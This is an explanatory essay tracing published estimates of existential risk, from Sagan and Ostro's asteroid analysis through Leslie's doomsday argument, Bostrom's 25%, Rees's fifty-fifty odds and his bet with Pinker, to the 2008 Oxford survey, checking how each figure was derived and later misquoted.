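Sagan compared a natural risk with a technological one most directly in 1994, when a comet was about to hit Jupiter and some weapons scientists were proposing to defend the Earth from asteroids with nuclear explosives. *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), which he wrote with Steven Ostro, an astronomer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that an asteroid about 1.5 km across would ruin agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people, and that such impacts happen every few hundred thousand years. The chance of such an impact in the next century is therefore one in a few thousand, or about 1 in 5,000 if the interval is 500,000 years. Current estimates for asteroids over 1 km are similar.

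This is an estimate for the collapse of civilisation, not for extinction. Sagan and Ostro also turned it into an average death rate:

1.5 billion deaths ÷ 500,000 years = 3,000 deaths a year

Smoking killed about 3 million people a year at the time, a thousand times as many. They recognise that one might put the end of civilisation in a class of its own, however improbable it is. But they reply that one should then consider everything else in that class, such as an airborne form of HIV, escaped biological weapons or runaway global warming. They ask whether anyone had systematically listed such dangers and shown that asteroids were the worst.

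### The deflection dilemma

A country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Sagan and Ostro admit that steering one into the Earth is harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Their example is the asteroid 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into the Earth in 2070. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids of around 1 km that cross the Earth's orbit, and only about one of these a century would come close enough to be usable. If a survey found all of the estimated 2,000, one would come close enough every few years.

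They give no probability that anyone would do this, but call it "unknown but probably much higher" than the chance of a natural impact. They put the natural risk at 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 a year, so even a slight chance of a suicidal dictator, a fanatic or a careless technician would exceed it. They recall that in 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans needed to survive.

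Sagan and Ostro advised searching for asteroids but putting off building the means to deflect them. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk. Their advice still seems sound for large asteroids, most of which astronomers have now found. There also seem to be fewer than 1,000 asteroids over 1 km rather than 2,000, so by their reasoning a usable one would come by about once a decade.

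The advice works less well for comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets made up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard, but that defending against them was beyond the world's means and would create even worse dangers.

Whether the misuse risk really is larger depends on who would want an asteroid weapon. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* rejects the worry. Sagan's own work on nuclear winter gives one reason for doubt. A state with 1,000 warheads could wreck the world's climate within days by burning cities, so it has little use for an asteroid that might take years to arrive and that other countries could see coming. An asteroid would mainly help an attacker with only a handful of large warheads, but few such attackers could also manage the powerful rockets, precise tracking and series of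 undetected explosions in deep space that it would require. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but possibly still more likely than a natural one.

Accidents may be a more realistic concern than attacks. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (Boley and Byers, 2021) discusses missions to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass close to Earth in 2029. A spacecraft that hit Apophis by mistake might nudge it into a keyhole, a small region near Earth from which an asteroid returns years later on a collision course. Even a justified deflection, if it fails halfway, can shift the danger to people who were not in the asteroid's original path. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) calls this the "Real Deflection Dilemma".

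### The "time of perils"

Sagan retold the asteroid argument in his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) through the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily. Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over* recounts that the citizens drained a marsh to improve public health, and their enemies then destroyed the city, which the marsh had protected.

The same book places nuclear weapons and asteroids in a larger pattern. Sagan imagines that intelligent life evolves on many planets and then invents technology that can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they do with it and get safely through this "time of perils", while others perish. He doesn't estimate the proportion that survive.

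In *Cosmos* (1980), Sagan used the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate how many civilisations exist in the galaxy. He supposed that technical civilisations had arisen on about a billion planets. If they typically destroy themselves within decades of inventing radio astronomy, only about ten exist at any one time. If 1% of them survive and last as long as stars and planets do, there are about 10 million. The 1% was a supposition that showed how much the answer depends on survival, and nobody has observed another civilisation to check it against, so it should not be quoted as a 99% chance that humanity will fail to survive.

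The estimate of 500 trillion future people also depends on the dangerous period ending and the risk of extinction then staying close to zero. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century for ever, it would last about 10,000 years on average, and the expected number of future people would be about 500 billion, a thousand times fewer. Sagan hoped that settling other worlds would help to lower the risk, because a disaster on one planet could not then kill everyone. Settlement would protect humanity against asteroids, but it might not protect against war, because settlers could take their weapons with them.

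## John Leslie in 1996 and Nick Bostrom in 2002

John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, gave a probability for human survival in his book *The End of the World* (1996), whereas Sagan had warned of extinction without saying how likely it was. As quoted in the engineer Ronald Bracewell's review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), Leslie was inclined to put humanity's chance of lasting another five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", and found this encouraging. Later accounts usually shorten this to a 30% risk of extinction within 500 years, but "perhaps as high as" makes 30% the lowest risk he had in mind.

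### A 30% risk over five centuries

If the risk is the same in every century, the chance of surviving one century is the fifth root of 0.7, and the risk per century is

1 − 0.7^(1/5) = 1 − 0.931 = 6.9%

The 2021 version of Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* instead gives "around 9% per century". That is too high, because a 9% risk in each of five centuries gives a total risk of 38%, not 30%. Simply dividing 30% by five gives 6%. Leslie did not expect the risk to be constant. He thought, for example, that self-copying machines too small to see could not threaten anyone for another two or three centuries.

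A month before the book came out, Leslie (1996) published a higher figure in *The end is nigh*, putting the risk over the same five centuries at 40%, or 9.7% a century. He had first thought of 5%, or about 1% a century, and called that number a "guesstimate" drawn from a survey of dangers. He noted that the Soviet Union's bombs remained after its collapse and that accidental war might have become more likely. He also warned that gene splicing could produce new diseases and that an attacker's own vaccine might fail. When the rabbit disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed 998 of every 1,000 infected animals, and Leslie saw no guarantee that people would never meet something similar. He also discussed runaway greenhouse warming, physics experiments and computers that replace humans, but gave supernovae and asteroids only half a sentence.

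Bracewell complained that Leslie discussed all these risks at length but never combined them. Leslie's reason was that the total cannot exceed 100%. That is a good reason not to add the risks, but he could have multiplied the chances of surviving each. Three independent dangers, each with a 40% chance of striking, add up to 120%, but the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Such a calculation would have made Leslie's reasoning easier to check, although its inputs would still have been guesses.

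### How the doomsday argument works

Leslie moved away from 5% because of an argument about probability, not because of new information about bombs or diseases. The Cambridge cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. Leslie published it in 1989.

*The Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 2002) explains the idea with two urns that look the same. One contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other contains a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. Drawing a 7 is 100,000 times as likely with the ten-ball urn, so the chance that they picked that urn rises from 50% to 99.999%.

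Leslie reasons about people in the same way. About one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, a person alive today has a fairly ordinary place in history. If humanity fills the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one person in ten million will have lived this early. Leslie thinks people should be reluctant to believe they are so exceptional when there is an easy alternative.

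Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this reluctance into a number. Suppose there are only two possibilities: either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Someone gives the smaller total a 1% chance after considering all the known dangers. They then take into account that they are roughly the 60 billionth human. If they can treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, the chance of having exactly that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion under the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion under the larger one. The smaller total therefore makes their birth rank 1,000 times as likely, and its new probability is

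(1% × 1,000) ÷ (1% × 1,000 + 99% × 1) = 91%

In Bostrom's example, the probability rises from 5% to 98%. The exact birth rank does not affect this result as long as it is below 200 billion.

In this example, "doom soon" means extinction after another 140 billion births, which would take more than 900 years if the population were 12 billion and people lived 80 years (about 150 million births a year). The argument raises the probability of early extinction from every cause by the same factor, so it is no reason to fear technology more than asteroids.

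The shift from 1% to 91% is far larger than the one Leslie made. Going from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 8, and going from 5% to 40% by about 13, whereas the example multiplies them by 1,000. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports Leslie's explanation that the universe may well be indeterministic. If the future is still open, there is no fact yet about how many people will ever live, so it is harder to regard anyone as a random draw from that total. This is a reason to weaken the argument, but it does not determine by how much. The final 30% therefore depends on two guesses, one about the dangers and one about how much to discount the argument.

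### Objections to the doomsday argument

The urn example involves a real random draw, but nobody drew today's people at random from the whole of human history, so the argument needs another reason to treat them as a random sample. Leslie argues that most people who assume this will be right. If 100,000 civilisations of similar size arise in the universe and everyone in them believes that theirs is the first, only about one person in 100,000 is correct. However, this defends a general policy for people who know nothing else about their position, and people today know a good deal about theirs, including that nobody has yet settled another planet.

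Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, treats the random draw as a factual claim with testable consequences and concludes that it fails the tests. Bracewell had made almost the opposite complaint, that no observation could ever refute the anthropic reasoning behind the argument. *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, in the London Review of Books, calls the argument a "probabilistic illusion" that depends on hidden assumptions.

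One of those assumptions concerns who is included in the draw. If people's distant descendants change themselves so much that they no longer count as human, the total number of humans ever to live could be small without anybody dying early. The calculation would be the same, but it would predict a transformation rather than a catastrophe.

In 1992, the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks raised a different objection, that a given person is more likely to exist if more people exist. In the example, the larger total offers 1,000 times as many chances to be born, which exactly cancels the effect of the birth rank and leaves the 1% unchanged. Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow similarly counts one's own existence as evidence. But anyone who reasons this way must strongly favour theories with enormous populations before looking at any other evidence, which many philosophers find as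 hard to accept as the doomsday argument.

Bostrom thinks the argument "ultimately fails", but that most popular refutations of it are mistaken. Leslie continued to defend it in more cautious terms. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he concludes that humans "may well have a good chance" of surviving five centuries. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he admits that how to apply the principle is controversial and claims only that the chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high".

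### Gott's version

The Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott found a simpler version independently and published it in 1993. He assumes that the present is a random moment in the lifetime of whatever he is observing, so there is a 95% chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that lifetime. When 2.5% of the lifetime has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and when 97.5% has passed, it is one thirty-ninth as long. Since *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, Gott estimates with 95% confidence that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

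His favourite success was the Berlin Wall. When he saw it in 1969, it was eight years old, and the same method gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

For humanity, the answer depends heavily on whether one measures the past in years or in births. Bostrom argues that births are the right unit, because the population has grown and a random person is therefore more likely to live late than early. The table compares the two, again assuming 150 million births a year:

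| | Measured in years | Measured in births |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 200,000 years | 60 billion births |
| 95% range for the future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births, or about 10 to 16,000 years |
| Chance of extinction within 500 years | 0.25% | 56% |

Leslie's 30% lies between two results of one method that differ by a factor of more than 200.

Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores everything else that people know. A member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not predict the monument's future from its age. Gott himself accepts some exceptions. For example, wedding guests shouldn't use the method to forecast how long the marriage will last, because they came to see it begin. But people also know a lot about the dangers humanity faces, and Leslie's version at least starts from an estimate of them.

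### What Bostrom's 25% refers to

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) estimates the probability that "an existential disaster will do us in", with no time limit. He writes that in his "subjective opinion", "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided", and adds that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He does not use the doomsday argument to reach this figure. He thinks the argument may be sound in theory, but that the actual human situation does not meet some of the conditions for applying it.

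Nor does it cover only extinction. The paper divides existential disasters into four classes:

- In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a "crunch", people survive but never become "posthuman", Bostrom's term for a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives.
- In a "shriek", a posthuman world does arise, but it realises only a small part of what was possible, perhaps because a badly programmed superintelligence runs it.
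- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses almost everything worth valuing. Bostrom includes conquest by aliens in the distant future here.

If humanity lived for another million years but never got much beyond today's technology, that would be a crunch and would count towards the 25%. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a "substantial probability". He did not say how much of the 25% was extinction.

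Later accounts have changed both the event and the period that Bostrom's estimate covers. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The likelihood of extinction* gives his figure as a chance of more than 25% "that humans will go extinct", though it notes that he set no date. Others report that he thought it misguided to put the probability of near-term extinction below 25%. The confusion may come from the phrase "do us in", which suggests extinction, and from the paper's next paragraph, which mentions "a couple of centuries or less". But that paragraph is about which risks are greatest over such a period, not how large they are in total. Wikipedia's 2021 article correctly describes the figure as existential risk "over the long term".

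The error matters because converting the 25% into a risk per century requires inventing a time period. The risk would be 5.6% a century if spread evenly over five centuries, but 0.3% if spread over 10,000 years.

### Bostrom's reasons for the 25%

Bostrom describes two ways to estimate the total. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability and combine them. He lists the disasters without giving probabilities, and ranks the bangs roughly by likelihood as "a basis for further discussion". Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, badly programmed superintelligence and engineered disease. Natural disease is ninth out of eleven and asteroids or comets are tenth. He leaves out supervolcanoes as too unlikely. The ranking supports his view that human activity creates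 most of the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

The untested technologies near the top of the list have no safety record, but the lack of one does not support an estimate of 25% any more than one of 2% or 60%.

Bostrom's next reason is that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error. He argues that they must foresee new dangers and act before the first disaster, and that institutions built around smaller accidents may do this badly. This makes prevention harder, which is a reason to raise an estimate of the risk somewhat. The reason is weaker where a milder version of the disaster can come first. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk from large ones, and near misses with nuclear weapons could serve a similar purpose, but he thinks most of the serious risks have no precedent.

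Bostrom also warns that, because of selection effects, humanity's past survival may not be a reason to expect that it will continue, an idea he and others later developed as the anthropic shadow. Even if he is right, this weakens an argument for low risk without showing that the risk is high or providing an estimate of it. He thinks the absence of visible alien civilisations is weak evidence about humanity's chances. It might mean that civilisations usually destroy themselves, but a very unlikely step in the evolution of life could explain it equally well.

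Of Bostrom's reasons, his simulation argument comes closest to supporting a number. Bostrom argues that anyone who believes they are not living in a simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman or that almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run many simulations of their ancestors. Someone who considered these two possibilities and living in a simulation equally likely would put the first at one in three. Since never becoming posthuman counts as an existential disaster, that alone would exceed 25%. However, the argument gives no reason to consider the three equally likely, and someone who thinks advanced civilisations would have no interest in such simulations can put the risk much lower.

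None of these reasons produces 25% on its own, and Bostrom says he lacks the space to show how they combine. He also writes that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if the probability were about 1%, so his case for studying it does not depend on the better-known 25%.

### Bostrom on probabilities in 2013 and later

In 2013 Bostrom gave a time horizon, writing that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century are "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He was describing other people's estimates, and he added that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. The range is compatible with what he wrote in 2002, since a 10% risk per century comes to 27% over three centuries.

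The support he cites for the range is thin. In a note, he gives the median of 19% from a 2008 conference survey that he helped to run and the 9.5% implied by the Stern Review. These figures are close to the ends of his range, but both are for extinction alone, and the Stern figure was only an assumption. Bostrom warns that the survey's respondents may not represent experts more widely.

He also says that "perhaps the strongest reason" for judging the total risk significant is how much is at stake. High stakes are a good reason to act on a small probability, but they do not make it larger. He thinks most of the risk this century may come from speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign precise probabilities.

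Bostrom's later work has dealt more with the conditions for catastrophe than with its probability. His 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball so far. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

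## Martin Rees's even odds for civilisation

The British astronomer Martin Rees published a higher number than Leslie or Bostrom, but for a less extreme outcome. In *Our Final Hour* (Rees, 2003), published in Britain as *Our Final Century*, he puts the odds that "our present civilisation" will last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty", as quoted in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* (Yetman, 2026). He therefore put the risk at 50% or more, just as Leslie put it at 30% or more.

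Rees published no calculation to support the number. He is a cosmologist, and in his lecture *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees, 2014) he says he discusses these dangers as a "citizen scientist", outside his own expertise.

### How a figure for civilisation became one for extinction

A civilisation can collapse while most people survive, and if the survivors rebuild it, the collapse was not an existential catastrophe. Rees did not say what share of collapses would end in extinction. His 50% estimate would imply an extinction risk of 2.5% if one in 20 did, and 0.05% if one in 1,000 did.

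Looking back on the book in 2014, Rees said he "didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out" but had thought people would be lucky to avoid "devastating setbacks".

The misreporting started with the publishers. Rees titled the book *Our Final Century?*, and his British publisher removed the question mark. Tickell's (2003) review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, gives the subtitle as "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival" and remarks that the publishers wanted to make readers' hair stand on end. The blurb in QBD's *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, a bookseller's page for the British edition, gives "our species" a 50/50 chance, and the American publisher's description gives "humanity" the same odds.

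Others repeated the error. An online encyclopedia's article on the book says that Rees put the probability of extinction before 2100 at around 50%. The introduction to a 2018 interview, Undark's *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, says he gave humanity "only a marginal chance" of surviving the century, although in his first answer Rees calls it "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out". Yetman quotes the sentence about civilisation correctly, but the headline refers to humanity. *Smile!*, New York Press's review of the American edition, correctly reported the odds as those of "our civilization".

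Rees's estimate is hard to check even when quoted correctly, because he did not say how much of "our present civilisation" would have to disappear. Civilisation's survival so far is little evidence against the estimate. A 50% risk spread evenly over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 is about 0.7% a year, which leaves an 85% chance of reaching 2026. Rees also expected the danger to grow as technology spread, so his view implies that the early years would be safer than average.

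### Why Rees thought the risk was so high

Rees worried most that small groups, or even individuals, would gain the means to kill on a huge scale. Building a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous facilities. *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021), an article he wrote with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, points out that biotechnology needs only small-scale equipment that also has peaceful uses. One of the book's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that tried and failed to obtain the Ebola virus in the 1990s.

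Rees worries less about terrorists with political aims, who have a reason not to release a disease because they cannot control where it spreads. His "worst nightmare" is a fanatic with biological training who thinks there are too many people on the planet and doesn't care who dies. Such fanatics may be very rare, but the danger also depends on how many people have the necessary skills. Suppose a million people could release a devastating pathogen, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release would be 63% a year. If only 1,000 people had the skills, it would be 0.1%.

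In a statement quoted by the science writer Matt Ridley, Rees predicted that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Pinker argues that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the "knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a superbug". He adds that complex plots usually fail because of mishaps, incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replies that even one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

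A disaster could also happen by accident. In 2011 researchers in the Netherlands and the United States showed that it was surprisingly easy to make the H5N1 influenza virus both deadlier and more transmissible. They wanted to prepare for natural mutations, but critics feared that such viruses could escape. Rees and Pinker cite an earlier leak from the Pirbright laboratory, which caused a British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Rees doubts that regulation can remove the danger, because he expects governments to enforce it no better worldwide than they enforce drug laws.

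Rees also discussed physics experiments. Yetman describes the worry that particle collisions could produce strangelets, a hypothetical form of matter that might engulf the Earth. Rees wanted experiments with a "doomsday downside" to go ahead only with public approval. Such an accident would both end civilisation and kill everyone, but it seems too unlikely to account for more than a tiny part of a 50% risk.

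Environmental damage is a slower danger. Rees fears that a larger and more demanding population will push ecosystems and the climate past points of no return. He admits that the environmental catastrophes predicted in the 1970s did not happen, but thinks they may only have been postponed. In 2014 he saw little risk of a climate catastrophe before 2050. Tickell, a former diplomat, also thought environmental problems were getting worse, but he did not think they threatened the survival of civilisation. He had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense" than Rees.

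Modern societies depend on one another, which helps to explain how Rees could think a collapse fairly likely and extinction very unlikely. He notes that English villages kept functioning in the 14th century even when the Black Death killed half their people. He thinks a modern society could break down once its hospitals overflowed, which might happen when a disease had killed well under 1% of the population. COVID-19 later overwhelmed hospitals in several countries without causing a general breakdown. This suggests that societies are tougher than Rees feared, although a disease that killed more people of working age would test them more severely.

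### Natural hazards as a fixed baseline

*Our Final Hour* has a chapter called "Baseline natural hazards: asteroid impacts", and Rees has used natural risk as a baseline ever since. He says the annual danger from asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes is the same now as it was for the Neanderthals. If the natural risk is low and constant, any large increase in the total must come from people. He still thought it worth spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the asteroid risk, because an impact would do so much damage.

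In 2014 Rees said that in any year of the Cold War, thermonuclear destruction was about 10,000 times as likely as an asteroid impact. The implied chance of nuclear destruction depends on which asteroids he meant. He says that a body a few kilometres across hits the Earth about once every ten million years. Ten thousand times that rate is 0.1% a year, or about 4% over a Cold War of 45 years. That is far below Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis alone (at least one in three), which Rees quotes in the same passage. If he meant asteroids over 1 km, which hit about once every 600,000 years, the chance is 1.7% a year, or 53% over the whole Cold War.

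Disease is an exception to this pattern of constant natural risk. Tickell wanted more in the book about new natural diseases such as AIDS and SARS. Rees and Pinker later agreed that natural pandemics are "probably a growing" threat.

### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees made one prediction that people could check well before 2100. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. Pinker bet against him in 2017. The loser would pay $400 to charity, and Rees "fervently hoped to lose".

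Rees used "bioerror" to mean an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The bet excluded natural pandemics. According to the composer Bob Ostertag's blog, the casualty count would be the highest figure from three health bodies, including the World Health Organization. Casualties would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not those whom the pathogen killed only indirectly. Fewer than a million deaths could therefore meet the threshold. The threshold was also far from the end of civilisation, since a million people are about one in 7,800 of the world's 2020 population.

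Pinker thought that an extreme and very specific kind of disaster is unlikely if nothing like it has ever occurred. He also argued that people take pessimists more seriously than optimists, although past predictions of doom had all proved false. Rees answered that a long run of gradual improvement can end in one sudden loss, as it does in financial markets. Both accepted that pandemics and wars follow a distribution with a "thick tail", in which extreme events are rare but not astronomically rare. They disagreed about how reassuring it was that no such disaster had happened yet, when the ability to cause one was spreading.

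COVID-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. Ridley counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December, so deaths in the second half of the year alone passed the threshold. The outcome of the bet depended only on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan.

When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men agreed that they could not rule out a laboratory leak, so they postponed the decision. On 2 June 2021, The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* nevertheless said it was "already clear" that Rees had won. Two weeks later, Rees and Pinker wrote that the bet might never be settled.

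In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle their bet with a question from the forecasting website Metaculus. *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) asked whether two agencies would say that COVID-19 more likely than not came from a laboratory. Ridley reports that the list had 11 agencies, including the WHO and the national agencies of the United States and China. Two such statements would have made Rees the winner. The question closed with the answer "No", so Pinker won the bet under the agreed test.

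That result is weak evidence about where the virus came from, because an agency that took no position counted in Pinker's favour. Ridley, who thinks Rees was right, predicted in December 2024 that "bureaucratic inertia" would decide the bet. One of the agencies, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker told Ridley that he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he won despite thinking a leak slightly more likely than not. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards a leak. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explains that a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline, whereas a scientific judgement should consider all the relevant evidence. He agrees that his win does not settle the scientific question.

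Researchers still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The website Science-Based Medicine reports that 23 of the 27 original members of a WHO advisory group consider a natural spillover from animals the most likely explanation, though not a proven one. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, finds odds of 14,900 to 1 in favour of a laboratory leak. He multiplies four factors, each of which measures how much better a leak explains some part of the evidence: 2.3 × 20 × 27 × 12. If each factor were three times too high, the odds would fall to about 180 to 1. With odds this long, most of the remaining doubt is about whether the model is right.

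A laboratory origin would show that Rees was right about accidents, but it would not confirm his fear of a lone fanatic. A natural origin would mean that no human-made biological disaster of this size happened by his deadline, despite the spread of biotechnology. Neither origin would be much evidence for or against his 50% estimate, because civilisation survived an event with several times the casualties that the bet required.

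### Rees's view since 2003

Rees has kept the same general outlook. In the 2018 interview with Undark, he expected "a bumpy ride through this century" and setbacks that would spread globally. He accepted Pinker's evidence that most people's lives had improved, but thought that new technology had exposed society to unlikely disasters with immense consequences. In another interview about his 2018 book, he said people would be lucky to escape "at least some catastrophic setbacks". CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that he co-founded, quotes this interview on its website.

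Rees sounded at least as worried on the podcast Keen On America, in an episode recorded after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He said that the prospect of a catastrophe in the next 10 or 20 years was "perhaps higher than it's ever been". Unlike Hinton, he was "very skeptical" that AI would take over. He was more afraid of engineered diseases and of failures in the networks that run electricity grids and the internet, which he thought could make society collapse within two or three days. These interviews do not show whether he would still put the odds at fifty-fifty, because he gave no new probability in any of them and a "catastrophe" or "setback" could be much less serious than the end of civilisation.

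## The 2008 Oxford conference survey

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees each published a personal opinion, but in July 2008 Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg collected the opinions of a group. They circulated an informal survey at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford. In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), they reported that the median answer for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. Writers were still quoting that figure more than a decade later.

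### Who attended

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, ran the conference from 17 to 20 July. Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008) describes the participants as leading experts and scholars from many disciplines. Hughes, one of the speakers, wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) that the aim was to bring together contributors to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a new book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Reason's *TEOTWAWKI!* lists among the speakers a physicist from CERN, an astronomer who studied impacts, two specialists in molecular nanotechnology (the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom) and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

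Not everyone there was necessarily an expert, since the Future of Humanity Institute (2008) let people register through its website. People who give up four days to discuss the end of the world probably also worry about it more than most. Bostrom (2009), in *The future of humanity*, made a similar point about authors: those who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books on them. (In the same passage he applied his 25% from 2002 to "this century", a time limit that the 2002 paper did not set.)

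The respondents had also been listening to one another. According to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, Bostrom told a small audience on the opening evening that all the biggest risks come from human beings. The article's account of his talk also mentions Rees's fifty-fifty odds for civilisation. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say which day people filled in the survey, so it is unclear how much of this the respondents had heard by then.

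### What the survey asked

Participants gave "their best guess" at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For each of eight dangers they estimated the chance of at least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths and human extinction. They also estimated the total risk of extinction from all causes. The medians were:

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction | Extinction median as a share of the billion-dead median |
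|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
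| All causes | – | – | 19% | – |

The last column is calculated from the published medians.

The five-page report does not give the number of respondents, how many people received the survey, their occupations, or how the questionnaire defined terms such as "superintelligent AI". Its charts show each answer as a grey dot, shifted slightly to reduce overlap. A reader could estimate how many people answered each question by counting the dots, but not how many left it blank.

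Even the period that the separate estimates cover has been in some doubt. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of existential risk estimates, notes that the appendix by Beard and colleagues gives no time frame for the separate estimates. He thinks this is a mistake, and the report's opening paragraph supports his view, because it applies "before 2100" to all the disasters.

### Natural and engineered pandemics

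Respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people (60% against 30%). But they thought an engineered pandemic was more likely to kill a billion, and their median estimate of extinction risk was 40 times as high for engineered pandemics as for natural ones.

Biology gives a reason to expect a gap like this. Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) explains that a very deadly germ tends to kill its hosts before they can pass it on, so natural selection usually works against extreme deadliness. Of 833 plant and animal extinctions recorded since 1500, researchers attributed only 31 to infectious disease, and none of the mammals or amphibians among those 31 lived worldwide, as humans do. Someone designing a germ might be able to combine deadliness with easy spread. This explains the direction of the gap but not its size. To cause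 human extinction, an engineered germ would still have to reach remote islands and people in isolation.

History provides a rough check on the respondents' 5% estimate for a natural pandemic that kills a billion people, or about 15% of the world's population in 2008. The Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth are the only events in the past 2,000 years known to have killed more than a tenth of humanity. That rate would imply a chance of about 9% between 2008 and 2100. The respondents' estimate is somewhat lower, which is reasonable if modern medicine has reduced the risk more than air travel has increased it.

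COVID-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, so one of the million-death events has already happened. If the virus came from an animal, this was the natural pandemic to which the median respondent gave a 60% chance. If it leaked from a laboratory, its category depends on whether anyone had altered it, and the published categories have no obvious place for a natural virus that escapes from a laboratory.

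### AI, nanotechnology and war

For AI, the median is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction. The simplest explanation is that many respondents thought an AI catastrophe that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. A machine able to kill a billion people despite their resistance might well be able to kill the rest, whereas a war usually ends when one side gives up. However, equal medians do not show that every respondent thought this way. If three people answer 2%, 5% and 20% for a billion deaths and 1%, 5% and 6% for extinction, both medians are 5%, although only one person gave the same answer to both questions.

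The AI figure accounts for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligent machine before 2100, so it is not directly comparable with the conditional estimates from later surveys of AI researchers.

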